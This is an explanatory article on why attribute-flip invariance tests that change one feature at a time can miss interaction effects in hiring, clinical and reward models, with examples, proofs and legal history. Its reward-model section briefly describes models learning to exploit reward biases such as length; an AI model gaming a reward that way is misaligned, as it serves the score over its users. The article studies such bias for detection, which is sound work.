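# Interaction effects missed by one-attribute-at-a-time invariance tests

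## What an attribute-flip test checks

An invariance test checks whether a model's output stays the same when a tester changes an input feature that should not affect it, such as the gender of a job applicant or the length of an answer. Researchers run these tests on hiring software, medical systems and the language models behind chatbots, usually changing one feature at a time. A model can pass every such test and still treat a particular combination of features differently, which statisticians call an interaction.

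Suppose a model reads a résumé and returns a score from 0 to 100. A résumé that states the applicant is a White man scores 70. A tester changes only "man" to "woman" and gets 70 again. The tester then restores the original, changes only "White" to "Black", and gets 70 again. The model passes both tests, but it gives the same résumé a 62 when the applicant is a Black woman, a combination neither test tried.

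| Score (invented numbers) | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 70 | 70 |
| Woman | 70 | 62 |

An *attribute* is a feature of the input that the output should not depend on, here gender or race. A *profile* assigns a value to every attribute under test, so the table has four profiles. The *baseline profile* is where the tester starts, in this case the white man. The *context* is everything else in the input: the work history, the job advert and the wording of the instructions. A *flip test* changes one attribute, holds the rest of the input fixed and compares the two outputs. The *flip difference* is the output after the flip minus the output before it. It was zero for both of the tester's flips, but a gender flip starting from the Black man would have given −8.

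A flip on one résumé is weak evidence, so testers repeat the flip over many inputs and take the signed mean of the flip differences, called the *average flip effect*. For a model f and n inputs, it equals (1/n) Σ [f(xᵢ′) − f(xᵢ)], where xᵢ is the i-th input and xᵢ′ is the same input after the flip. Because the differences keep their signs, a gain of five points on one résumé cancels a loss of five on another.

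Calling something an attribute involves a judgement about what should affect the answer. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender and had a language model sort them under a fixed policy. A flip test makes sense only for the 1,737 pairs whose two answers should match, such as requests for cooking instructions from a Black and a White user. In 379 pairs the answers should differ, as when one prompt asks for notable female filmmakers and the other for male ones. For the remaining 466, matching or different answers would both be reasonable.

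### Two uses

The older use of attribute-flip tests is to detect discrimination, and economists applied them to human employers before anyone applied them to software. In a correspondence audit, a researcher builds résumés that are equivalent in every job-relevant respect, varies the signals of a protected characteristic, and compares how the selection process treats them. In a much-copied example published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that employers called back applicants with White-sounding names more often than applicants with Black-sounding ones. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) applies the method to automated hiring tools. Companies now have a legal reason to check for such bias. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) note in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* that the EU's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk and that New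 York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.

The second use is testing reward models. Developers train a reward model to score answers, then use its scores to train another model. If the reward model gives points for length, the other model learns to write needlessly long answers. A flip test checks whether the learned reward ignores an attribute that developers don't want to optimise for. Sometimes the attribute is demographic. The test in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) puts "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of otherwise identical answers. Often the attribute is stylistic. The procedure in *DynaCF* (2026) starts with a preferred and a rejected answer, and neutralises the formatting, verbosity or tone of the preferred one. It then records how much the gap between the two scores changes, and whether the preferred answer drops below the rejected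 one.

### Three questions

People who say that a model "is biased" may mean any of three things, and a flip test bears on only two of them.

An attribute-flip test can check whether changing an attribute changes the output for a given input. In *Fairness Testing*, Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017) call software causally fair with respect to an attribute if changing that attribute does not change the output for any possible input. They measure departures from causal fairness as the fraction of inputs whose output changes. For yes-or-no decisions, later researchers call a fraction of this kind the flip rate.

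A flip test can also check whether the average decision changes. Galhotra and colleagues imagine a bank's loan program whose applicants are either green or purple. Suppose the program would accept one applicant only as green and another only as purple. Both decisions depend on race, but the average effect of the flip is zero. Effects can also cancel partly. When Demir and colleagues had a reward model score the same answers under prompts that differed only in race, the White version scored 0.243 higher on average, on the model's own scale. The average size of the change, ignoring its direction, was 0.508. The White version scored higher in 69% of cases, so many of the differences ran the other way and partly cancelled the rest.

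The last question is whether two groups in a population receive different outcomes. Suppose the loan program uses only income and savings, and older applicants tend to have more of both. Flipping age never changes a decision, yet a larger share of older applicants get loans. The reverse can also happen. In another example from Galhotra and colleagues, the program lends to a random 30% of purple applicants and to the 30% of green applicants with the largest savings. The same share of each group gets loans, although the program uses race to determine how it handles each application.

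The average flip effect equals the gap between groups when the rest of the input has the same distribution in both groups. A tester can construct a set of résumés that meets this condition, but real applicant pools rarely meet it. Passing a flip test is no evidence about the third question. Fairness researchers usually class the first question as individual fairness and the third as group fairness. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) sets out this division.

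### Making the change in text

Flipping an attribute in a spreadsheet means editing one cell, but in text the tester has to choose words that convey the attribute. The most direct method is to state it. Ul Haq and colleagues insert one line at the top of a CV, either a label such as "Gender: Female" or just a name. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (*Small Changes, Large Consequences*, 2025) use 100 first names for each of four groups, all with the surname Williams, and in some runs add clubs, awards and volunteering that fit the identity.

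These methods can give different results. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared names, dialect, earlier conversation and stated labels across 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. For each prompt, it measured how far a cue moved the answer from the one given without any cue. The shifts for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98 when the cue type was the same, while shifts for the same group correlated at only about 0.66 across different cue types. The shift therefore depended more on how the prompt signalled race than on which race it signalled, and for some models the direction of the Black–White gap depended on the cue. Part of the reason is that cues also signal other attributes. A name, for example, hints at age, class and region, as Seshadri and colleagues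 acknowledge.

Swapping pronouns or race terms can also introduce errors. "Her" becomes "him" or "his" depending on the sentence, and swapping "black" and "white" everywhere would alter "Black Friday" and "the White House". Demir and colleagues handle both problems with fixed rules. A swap can also change the grammar of the surrounding text. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), replacing "she" with singular "they" also changed "was" to "were" in 34 of 240 pairs, and those pairs shifted one reward model's preferences.

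Adding any label to a profile can affect a model's output. In *Investigating Intersectional Bias in Large Language Models using Confidence Disparities*, Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two workers a pronoun referred to, and found that confidence fell even when the added word was "White" or "cisgender". Ul Haq and colleagues found a similar effect in Laya, a small model that returns decisions without generating text. Adding "Gender: Female" lowered CVs by 1.15 places on average, and adding "Gender: Male" lowered them by 1.26. A tester who compared only the female version with the unlabelled CV would have reported a penalty on women, even though the male version also fell. It is safer to label the baseline profile too and compare the two labelled versions.

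Length and tone are harder still to flip, because no single word determines them. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) observes that it is very hard to create a counterpart of length 50 for an answer of length 100. Testers often use a language model for such rewrites, but it tends to fix typos and tidy the prose as well. In *RATE* (2024), Reber, Richardson and colleagues have the model rewrite the text twice, first to flip the attribute and then to flip it back. They compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, so that both texts have had their typos fixed. The side effects cancel on average if they do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the reward is additive.

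Even a perfect edit provides limited evidence about people. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Instability Floors* that swapping a descriptor tests whether the output depends on those words, but does not show how a patient's whole record would read if the patient had belonged to another group.

### The noise baseline

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured this in a clinical agent, a language model that works through a case in stages from triage to prescription. They ran it ten times on each of sixteen invented cases, with identical wording each time. Pairs of runs differed on an action 8.7% of the time. The rate was 2.2% for moving the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for caution over controlled drugs, and across six models the overall rate ranged from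 2.5% to 23.7%. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which is supposed to remove the randomness, eliminated the differences in three of four models on the researchers' own machine, but not in a model they accessed through a company's servers.

A flip rate means little until the tester subtracts this noise, and even then it is insensitive to small differences. Suppose a model prescribes an opioid with probability p for one version of a patient and q for the other. Single runs of the two versions disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), which equals the average of the versions' self-disagreement rates, 2p(1 − p) and 2q(1 − q), plus (q − p)². With p at 0.5 and q at 0.6, the expected flip rate is 50%, and 49 of those 50 points are noise. The ten-point gap in who gets pain relief adds only one point. A flip rate no higher than the noise is therefore not evidence that the model ignores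 the attribute. Recording the direction of each change helps because random changes fall equally in both directions, but a signed test can still miss real effects that cancel out across cases.

Ul Haq and colleagues encountered this problem in their hiring audit. They scored 572 unchanged CVs seven times with two OpenAI models and looked at which candidates made the top five for each job. For GPT-6 Luna, an average of 29.6% of the reference shortlist dropped out on a plain rerun, and between 24.5% and 50.0% dropped out after a demographic line was added. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the rerun figure was 18.3%, and the demographic lines displaced only 3.7% to 14.8%. Neither model showed a statistically significant average effect on scores, but the researchers rightly do not conclude from this that the models are unbiased.

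Rerunning a model on identical inputs catches only one kind of noise. The model may give the same answer every time and still give a very different one when a comma changes, so testers also need edits that should make no difference. Seshadri and colleagues tested such edits on models that rank résumés by their similarity to a job advert. Replacing a name with another from the same race and gender pushed résumés out of the top places about as often as changing the race or gender did. With one model, turning line breaks into spaces removed 73% of the top five. It is hard to call the effect of a Black name racial bias when a missing line break has a larger effect, though the distinction may not matter to an applicant who loses an interview.

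The format of the question can also produce a difference. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) made models choose between nearly identical résumés and found a selection ratio of 0.39 relative to an Anglo comparator, which would look like severe discrimination in a real firm. The disparity disappeared when the models could declare a tie. In the rankings from *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), being listed first raised a candidate by 0.094 standard deviations, while no demographic difference exceeded 0.049.

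Few audits report any of these baselines. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, complain that researchers rarely compare the share of answers that change under a flip with the share that change when nothing is flipped. Their own design is a reasonable model for doing so. They used more than one name per group, compared each patient with a White man on the same case and the same random seed (the number that fixes the model's random draws), and measured the noise separately. In the larger of their two studies, none of 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

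### Why testers change one thing at a time

The obvious reason to flip one attribute at a time is cost. With ten two-valued attributes, flipping each one separately from a single baseline profile takes eleven versions of each input, including the baseline, while testing every combination takes 1,024. Each version must also be rerun and tested with alternative names and harmless edits. Ul Haq and colleagues spent $290.87 on GPT-6.1 Sol alone in an audit that tested three attributes one at a time.

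The better reason is that a single change leaves little doubt about the cause. If only one word differs and the difference in scores exceeds the noise, that word produced it. Reber and colleagues warn that looser comparisons can mislead. If a reward model scores cheerful answers higher on average than gloomy ones, but the gloomy answers happen to contain more typos, the typos may explain the gap. Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made this mistake. When they reworded their instructions, the contrast between Black and White applicants seemed to reverse, with a raw difference of −0.32 rating points. However, the two sets of names had been attached to different applications, and the difference shrank to −0.01 once the researchers compared like with like.

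Most fairness studies of language models look at one sensitive attribute at a time, according to Boufaied and colleagues. Ul Haq and colleagues list combined groups among their audit's omissions. Their stated labels give only one attribute per CV (gender, ethnicity or region of origin), so no label describes a Black woman.

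## When single flips are enough and when they fail

Changing one attribute at a time can still catch combinations. In the résumé example, the Black woman with the lower score is two flips from the White man, "man" to "woman" and then "White" to "Black". The tester made the first flip but went back to the White man before flipping race. Flipping race from the White woman would have exposed the eight-point drop.

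### The chain argument

The same reasoning covers any number of attributes. If two profiles x and y differ in m attributes, changing those attributes one at a time gives a chain of profiles x = z₀, z₁, …, zₘ = y in which neighbours differ in exactly one attribute. If a deterministic model f gives the same output before and after every flip from every profile, then f(z₀) = f(z₁) = … = f(zₘ). Since x and y could be any two profiles, the model's output in that context does not depend on the attributes, either singly or in combination. The proof needs no assumption about how the model works, and it also holds for attributes with more than two values.

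A flip test therefore misses an interaction only when the tester leaves out the flips that would show it. With k two-valued attributes, there are 2ᵏ profiles and k·2ᵏ⁻¹ possible flips, so ten attributes give 1,024 profiles and 5,120 flips. A tester could guarantee that no interaction is missed with just 1,023 flips that link all the profiles together, but would still have to run the model on all 1,024 profiles, which is the same as testing every combination.

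Most testers also accept small changes, either because the outputs are noisy or because a fraction of a point does not matter. Suppose no flip from any profile moves the output by more than a tolerance ε. The total change along a chain is at most the sum of the changes at each step, so

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ |f(z₁) − f(z₀)| + … + |f(zₘ) − f(zₘ₋₁)| ≤ mε ≤ kε.

Without further assumptions, this bound of k times the tolerance ε is the best possible, because a model that subtracts exactly ε for each attribute reaches it.

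Few real tests meet the proof's conditions. Testers start from one profile, average over inputs, skip profiles that look odd, and tolerate small changes, and each of these habits lets a different kind of non-invariant model pass.

### Starting from one baseline

Suppose a hiring model marks down applicants only if they are all three of Black, female and over 50. A tester who starts from a young White man and flips one attribute at a time will see no change. Repeating the test on 10,000 CVs will not help, because that varies the context but not the baseline profile. If the tester started from a Black woman over 50, each of the three flips would change the score, but nobody knows in advance which baseline to pick.

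Engineers and scientists who build simulations have long argued about this in sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's output depends on its uncertain inputs. The usual practice is to set every input to its best estimate and then move one at a time. Saltelli and Annoni (2010) criticized this practice with a geometric argument in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*. If three inputs each vary over a range of length one, their possible values form a cube. Moving one input at a time by up to ½ from the centre reaches the middle of each face but never a corner, and every point tested lies within a ball that just touches the faces. The ball fills about half of the cube. With ten inputs, the ball fills only 0.25% of the ten-dimensional cube, so at least 99.75% of the space goes unexplored. Most of the ball goes unexplored too, because the tested points all lie on a few lines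 through the centre.

The size of the space a test leaves out doesn't show whether the model has interactions there, and some models have none. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, accept one-at-a-time analysis if the model is proven to be linear. For two-valued attributes, the model only needs to be additive, meaning that each attribute shifts the output by the same amount whatever the others are. Flipping each attribute from one baseline then gives every flip difference. But a tester who uses only one baseline cannot tell whether the model is additive. UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016) gives the example of a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only at a particular combination of inputs, which an analyst who moves one input at a time would never see.

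Modellers still change one input at a time. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and judged that 42% failed to explore the inputs properly. In an earlier draft of the review (2017), they suggested some reasons. Modellers feel comfortable near their baseline, they expect the model to go wrong if they move several inputs at once, and they like knowing that a change in the output must have come from the one input they moved.

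That last reason is a good one, but it does not require a fixed baseline. A tester can draw a new random profile for each input and flip a single attribute from there. Each comparison still isolates one change, and over many comparisons the baselines spread across all the profiles. Morris proposed a way to do this with few runs in 1991, and *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models* (Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli, 2007) describes and refines it. The analyst starts at a random point and changes each input once, in random order, keeping the earlier changes. For k inputs, this sequence takes k + 1 runs of the model. The analyst then repeats it from other starting points, typically 10 to 50 times. With ten attributes and 20 sequences, that is 220 runs, and each attribute gets flipped from 20 random baselines. Saltelli and colleagues count Morris's design among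 the acceptable methods, even though it changes one input at a time, because it does so from many locations.

### Signed averages

Random baselines create a new problem if the tester then takes a signed average. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a classifier that accepts only Black men and White women:

| Decision | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
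| Man | Reject | Accept |
| Woman | Accept | Reject |

If race and gender are independent and each group makes up half of the population, the classifier accepts 50% of men, 50% of women, 50% of Black applicants and 50% of White applicants. It looks fair when groups are compared on one attribute at a time, even though it accepts every White woman and no Black women. Kearns and colleagues devised the example to warn about group statistics, not flip tests. Flipping either race or gender alone reverses the decision for every profile, so a tester who looks at individual decisions would notice the problem after one flip.

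A tester who looks only at the average flip effect may miss an interaction. If changing "man" to "woman" takes a White applicant from rejection to acceptance and a Black applicant from acceptance to rejection, the average is exactly zero with equal numbers of White and Black baselines. The cruder test, which uses only White men as baselines, does better here because every gender flip goes the same way and the average effect is 100 percentage points. For the rule against Black women over 50, however, one fixed baseline can miss the effect completely, while random baselines give a small but nonzero signed average because all the flips that matter push in the same direction. A tester who switches to random baselines should therefore also stop relying on the signed mean alone.

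Campolongo and colleagues noticed the same weakness in Morris's original design, which ranked inputs by the signed mean of their effects, so an important input could have a mean near zero. They proposed averaging the absolute values instead and reporting both means, which requires no extra runs. If both are high, the input always pushes the output in the same direction. If the signed mean is low but the absolute mean is high, the direction depends on the other attributes or, in a language model, the context.

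With language models, random differences cancel out in a signed mean but inflate an absolute one, so an absolute mean, like a flip rate, must be compared with its value under harmless edits. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, make this comparison by matching each flip with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text. They also fit a signed regression to recover the direction of the differences, which an absolute measure discards.

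Cancellation also occurs in practice. In *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) added the word "White" to test items about gender. One model's accuracy score rose by only 0.002, although 21% of its right answers became wrong and 22% of its wrong answers became right.

### Profiles that testers rule out

Testers often leave out profiles that seem implausible. Zhang and colleagues reject descriptions such as "child female employee" in an employment setting. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) generated 10,000 Indian personas with six identity attributes drawn independently, except that they paired each caste only with religions in which it occurs. Leaving out implausible profiles is sensible if the aim is to learn how a model treats people who exist, and a strange profile may also get a strange answer because it is strange. But a chain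 of single flips sometimes has to pass through an implausible profile.

A CV might show the applicant's gender and whether they went to a boys' or a girls' school. If a tester rules out women from boys' schools and men from girls' schools, the two remaining profiles differ in both attributes. This leaves no permitted single flips to test, so the model could score the man 70 and the woman 60 without failing a flip test.

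Excluding a profile does not always do this much damage. A tester who excludes pregnant men can still get from a man to a pregnant woman through a woman who is not pregnant. To check, the tester can list the permitted profiles, draw a line between any two that differ in one attribute, and see whether the lines join them all into one network. If they do, the chain argument still works, though the chains may be longer. For example, suppose profiles have three binary attributes and the tester excludes 100 and 010. The profiles 000 and 110 differ in two attributes, but the shortest permitted route between them (000, 001, 101, 111, 110) takes four flips, so the bound on their difference rises from 2ε to 4ε.

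If the network becomes disconnected, the simplest repair is to flip the linked attributes together, changing gender and school in one step. The tester then learns whether the pair matters, but not which attribute is responsible. Alternatively, the tester can include the implausible profile, but only as an intermediate step between plausible ones. The tester may also want to check whether the profile is really implausible, since a child listed as an employee, for instance, could be an actor.

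### Small changes that add up

A tolerance for small score changes can let through a large total bias when it is applied to each attribute separately. Suppose a model subtracts two points for each of five attributes, and the tester ignores any change below three points. Each flip passes from every baseline, but an applicant with all five attributes loses ten points. That loss is the sum of five small biases, with no interaction between the attributes.

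A cut-off makes this worse. Say the applicant would otherwise score 70 and the employer interviews everyone with at least 62. An applicant with four of the attributes scores 62 and gets the interview, while an applicant with all five scores 60 and does not. The decision depends on five attributes at once even though the score is a plain sum. O'Donnell (2021), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, lists this "all of these at once" rule among those that a weighted sum and a threshold can produce. Any employer who interviews the top scorers has a threshold of this kind. Recording scores or probabilities is therefore better than recording final decisions. Yang and colleagues point out that a count of changed answers misses a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85, even though that is a real change.

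*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) measures the accumulated change directly. It replaces all of a candidate's protected attributes with those of a privileged baseline in a single step, and flags the case if the decision changes. This would catch the applicant with five attributes. However, the comparison covers only the profiles that real candidates have, and it doesn't identify which attribute was responsible. It does tie the tolerance to the decision, which is useful because a small shift can reverse the outcome for someone near the cut-off but makes no difference to someone far below it.

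Text loosens the bound further because many wordings can express the same profile. One test might change "Michael" to "Emily", and another might start from "Sarah" and change her race. The two flips form a chain only if the model treats Emily and Sarah alike. A chain of k flips has k − 1 points where the wording can change between flips, so if rewording a profile can move the output by up to δ, the bound grows to kε + (k − 1)δ.

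For some models δ is about as large as ε. Yang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 919 medical exam questions and found that changing the patient's gender altered 14.9% of the answers, while paraphrasing one sentence altered 14.1%. The share of answers that change along a chain can't exceed the sum of the shares that change at each link. If flipping each of two other attributes changed as many answers as flipping gender, the upper limit for a chain of three flips and two joins would be 73%. The true figure would probably be much lower, but showing that would require more than the chain argument.

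### Influence and the Poincaré inequality

The chain argument demands that every flip from every profile pass. A tester who samples random baselines needs a version that works with averages, and computer scientists developed one for the study of yes-or-no rules. O'Donnell introduces it through voting. The *influence* of a voter is the chance that changing that vote would change the result, if everyone else votes at random. For a model, the influence of attribute i is the chance that flipping it in a random profile changes the output:

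Infᵢ[f] = Pr[f(x) ≠ f(x with attribute i flipped)].

Here each two-valued attribute in x is set independently, with both values equally likely, and the context stays fixed. An attribute's influence is its flip rate, the fraction of these random baselines on which flipping the attribute changes the decision in either direction. For a numerical output, O'Donnell defines influence as the average squared half-difference between the outputs for the attribute's two values. This equals the flip rate if "accept" counts as +1 and "reject" as −1.

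The absolute value of the average flip effect, measured as a change in the acceptance rate, never exceeds the influence. The two are equal when all flips that change the decision change it in the same direction, and the average is smaller when some change it in the opposite direction. The table gives both for three rules about gender and race, along with the variance of the decision across the four profiles.

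| Rule | Variance | Influence of gender | Influence of race | Sum of influences | Average effect of man → woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects all women | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −100 points |
| Rejects only Black women | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −50 points |
| Accepts only Black men and White women | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In every row the variance is no larger than the sum of the influences. This is the *Poincaré inequality*, and it holds for any function of independent, equally likely two-valued attributes:

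Var[f] ≤ Inf₁[f] + Inf₂[f] + … + Infₖ[f].

If the output differs between any two profiles, at least one attribute has an influence above zero, and single flips from random baselines will eventually reveal it.

For yes-or-no decisions, the inequality follows from the chain argument. We pick two profiles at random and change the first into the second one attribute at a time. At each step, the attribute already has the right value with probability 1/2, so nothing changes. Otherwise, the step flips attribute i of a random profile, which changes the decision with probability Infᵢ. The two original profiles therefore get different decisions with probability at most half the sum of the influences. If the model accepts a share p of all profiles, this probability is also 2p(1 − p). The variance is 4p(1 − p), twice that probability, so it is at most the sum of the influences.

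O'Donnell gives another proof, which also covers numerical outputs and shows how interactions count. He writes the function as a sum of terms, one for each set of attributes. The term for gender alone captures gender's separate effect, and the term for gender and race together captures what only the pair can explain. Each term adds its squared size once to the variance and once to the influence of every attribute in its set, so a term for three attributes counts three times in the sum of influences. The variance equals that sum only if there are no joint terms. Unsigned flips from random baselines are therefore, if anything, more sensitive to interactions than to separate effects of the same size. The signed average of an attribute, by contrast, reflects only the term for that attribute alone, which is why it is zero for the classifier of Kearns and colleagues.

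Sensitivity analysts arrived at nearly the same measure. Campolongo and colleagues describe a "total effect" index, which combines an input's own contribution to the output variance with the contributions of all its interactions with other inputs. For two-valued attributes, this index equals the influence divided by the output variance.

If a model accepts half of all profiles, the variance is 1, so by the inequality at least one of ten attributes must have an influence of 10% or more, which would be hard to overlook. A theorem of Kahn, Kalai and Linial, explained in *Lectures on noise sensitivity and percolation* (2011), raises this minimum from the order of 1/k to the order of (log k)/k. If a tester has instead established that none of the ten attributes has an influence above 1%, the variance is at most 0.1, so the model treats no more than 26 of the 1,024 profiles differently from the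 rest. O'Donnell's sharper version of the inequality for rare outcomes lowers that number to seven.

Those seven profiles also show the weakness of the approach. A model that rejects a single profile out of 1,024 has a variance of only 0.004, and each of the ten attributes has an influence of about 0.2%. The inequality is satisfied even though people with that profile never get an interview, because a bound on an average places little constraint on how the model treats a small subgroup.

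### How many random flips it takes

Random flips take longer to find a rule that depends on more attributes. If a rule applies only when k two-valued attributes all have particular values, flipping one of them changes the output only when the other k − 1 already have the required values. In a random profile, this happens with probability q = 1/2ᵏ⁻¹, so a tester who makes N independent flips of these attributes misses the rule with probability (1 − q)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% and solving for N gives the number of flips needed for a 95% chance of detecting the rule.

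| Attributes the rule needs | Chance that one flip reveals it | Flips for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 5 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 11 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 47 |
| 10 | 1/512 | 1,533 |

Testing from random baselines takes few runs to catch rules that need two or three attributes. The chance that a flip reveals such a rule depends only on how many attributes the rule needs, not on how many the tester is examining. With 30 attributes there are more than a billion profiles, but 11 of Morris's walks flip every attribute 11 times in only 341 runs. That gives a 95% chance of catching any given three-attribute rule, or somewhat more, because flipping any of the three attributes can reveal it. Testers who want certainty can use covering arrays, which are test plans that include every small combination of attribute values at least once.

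For rules that need all ten attributes, random flips take about three times as many runs as testing every profile once. Each flip compares two outputs, so 1,533 flips take 3,066 runs, and there are only 1,024 profiles.

The number of flips needed also depends on how the tester draws the profiles. Suppose the baselines come from a real applicant pool in which each value the rule requires occurs independently in 10% of people. Each flip then has a 1% chance of revealing a three-attribute rule, and the tester needs 299 flips instead of 11. Drawing all values with equal probability represents any real population poorly, but it tests rare groups as often as common ones, which is usually what someone looking for hidden rules wants.

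Finally, the table assumes that the model never changes its answer for any reason other than the rule. If harmless rewording altered 14.1% of answers, as it did for DeepSeek-R1, then 1,533 flips would produce about 216 changes unrelated to the rule and, on average, three caused by it. Even 11 flips would produce one or two false alarms.

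## Telling interaction apart from addition

A failed flip test shows that a model's output depends on an attribute. It does not show whether the attribute affects everyone alike or mainly affects people who also have some other attribute. To find out, a tester has to compare at least four versions of an input. Suppose two hiring models score the same résumé:

| Score (invented numbers) | White man | White woman | Black man | Black woman |
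|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 66 | 66 | 62 |
| Model B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 62 |

Both models score the Black woman eight points below the White man. Model A deducts four points for women and four for Black applicants, so a Black woman receives both deductions. Model B deducts eight points only from applicants who are both Black and women.

### The interaction contrast

The *additive prediction* for a combination is the output a tester would expect if each attribute's separate effect were simply added. For the Black woman, it is 70 − 4 − 4 = 62 under Model A and 70 − 0 − 0 = 70 under Model B. The *interaction* is the actual output minus the additive prediction. If f(g, r) is the score, with g = 1 for a woman and r = 1 for a Black applicant, then

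interaction = f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0).

Statisticians call this formula the interaction contrast. It gives 62 − 66 − 66 + 70 = 0 for Model A and 62 − 70 − 70 + 70 = −8 for Model B. The four versions of the résumé form a *quartet*, which crosses two values of one attribute with two values of another.

The contrast also equals the difference between two flip differences. Under Model B, changing "man" to "woman" lowers a Black applicant's score by eight points and leaves a White applicant's score unchanged, so the contrast is −8 − 0 = −8. Because the contrast combines four noisy outputs instead of two, it has twice the variance of a flip difference, and estimating it with the same precision takes about twice as many quartets as pairs.

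Testers can't tell who is treated differently from a contrast of −8 alone. The contrast would be the same if a model gave the White man 62 and everyone else 70, or if it gave White men and Black women 68 and the other two groups 72. The sign also depends on the baseline profile. Starting from the White woman instead of the White man changes Model B's contrast from −8 to +8. Testers should therefore publish all four outputs along with the contrast.

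With three attributes, the tester calculates the contrast for gender and race twice, once for younger applicants and once for older ones, and subtracts the first from the second. The *order* of an interaction is the number of attributes that must be considered together to detect it. If a rule marks down only Black women over 50, every two-attribute contrast starting from a young White man is zero, and only the three-attribute contrast, which uses eight outputs, reveals the rule.

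### DeGraffenreid and Crenshaw

American courts had to decide whether to consider combinations of attributes long before software testers did. Five Black women sued General Motors and the United Automobile Workers union after losing their jobs at the company's St. Louis plant. The facts here come from the appeal, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), before the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit. Before 1970, the plant had employed only one Black woman, a janitor. It employed some women to make seats and upholstery, but none were Black. When a recession came, the company laid off its newest workers first, as its union agreement required. In January 1974 the workforce fell from 8,561 to 6,378, and the layoffs included every Black woman in production.

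In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div.* (1976), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri agreed to consider race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". It reasoned that the seniority system did not perpetuate past sex discrimination, because General Motors had hired women for years before the Civil Rights Act of 1964. It accepted that the plaintiffs had stated a race discrimination claim, but dismissed it so that they could join another lawsuit against the company. The court feared that new protected classes would multiply, "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". The appeals court did not "subscribe entirely" to this reasoning, but upheld part of the result on other grounds.

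The ruling on sex discrimination has the same gap as a flip test from a single baseline. The women General Motors had hired were White, as Crenshaw (1989) points out in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, so their experience could not show how the company treated Black women. Crenshaw argued more generally that "the intersectional experience is greater than the sum of racism and sexism", which can be read statistically as a claim about interaction.

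Crenshaw described this as only one of the forms that discrimination against Black women can take. She wrote that they sometimes face the same discrimination as White women, sometimes the same as Black men, and sometimes "double-discrimination", the combined effect of practices that disadvantage people by race and by sex. They can also face discrimination specifically as Black women, which is not the sum of race and sex discrimination. She compared this to an accident at a crossroads, where the cars may have come from one direction or from all of them. Model A, which has no interaction, would be a case of double-discrimination.

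Another of her cases shows the opposite mistake. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, the court would not let a Black woman represent all women because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman. This left her with statistics on Black women alone, and the numbers were so small that promoting two Black women to supervisor would have brought the company to the expected level. The court found insufficient evidence of discrimination. An auditor who reported only interactions would make a similar mistake with Model A, where the interaction is zero but the Black woman still loses eight points.

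### The four-fifths rule

US employers often check for discrimination by dividing each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. The result is the *impact ratio*. Under a federal guideline called the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.80 suggests possible discrimination.

A combination can fail this rule without any interaction. Suppose an employer selects 40% of White men, and that being a woman and being Black each multiply the chance of selection by 0.85. The employer then selects 34% of White women, 34% of Black men and 28.9% of Black women. If race and sex are independent in the applicant pool, the impact ratios by sex and by race are both 0.85, which passes. The ratio for Black women compared with White men is 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72, which fails. If each attribute instead subtracted 6 percentage points, the employer would select 28% of Black women, a ratio of 0.70. As with small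 tolerances that add up across flips, protecting the combination requires a stricter limit on each attribute. When the effects multiply, each ratio must be at least 0.894 to guarantee 0.80 for the pair.

Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, report figures from real applicants that fit this pattern almost perfectly. They had language models score about 10,000 pairs of candidates and jobs, with personal details removed from the résumés, and used each model's median score as the cut-off. Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta, selected the following shares:

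| Selected by Llama 4 Maverick | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 66.6% | 53.9% |
| Women | 62.2% | 49.5% |

The contrast is 49.5 − 62.2 − 53.9 + 66.6 = 0, so the failure for Black women does not prove an interaction, even though their impact ratio was 0.744, compared with 0.928 for women as a whole and 0.810 for Black candidates as a whole. The model never saw a stated race or gender, so these figures describe outcomes in a population where experience and choice of job may differ between groups. They do not show how flipping either attribute would change the outcome.

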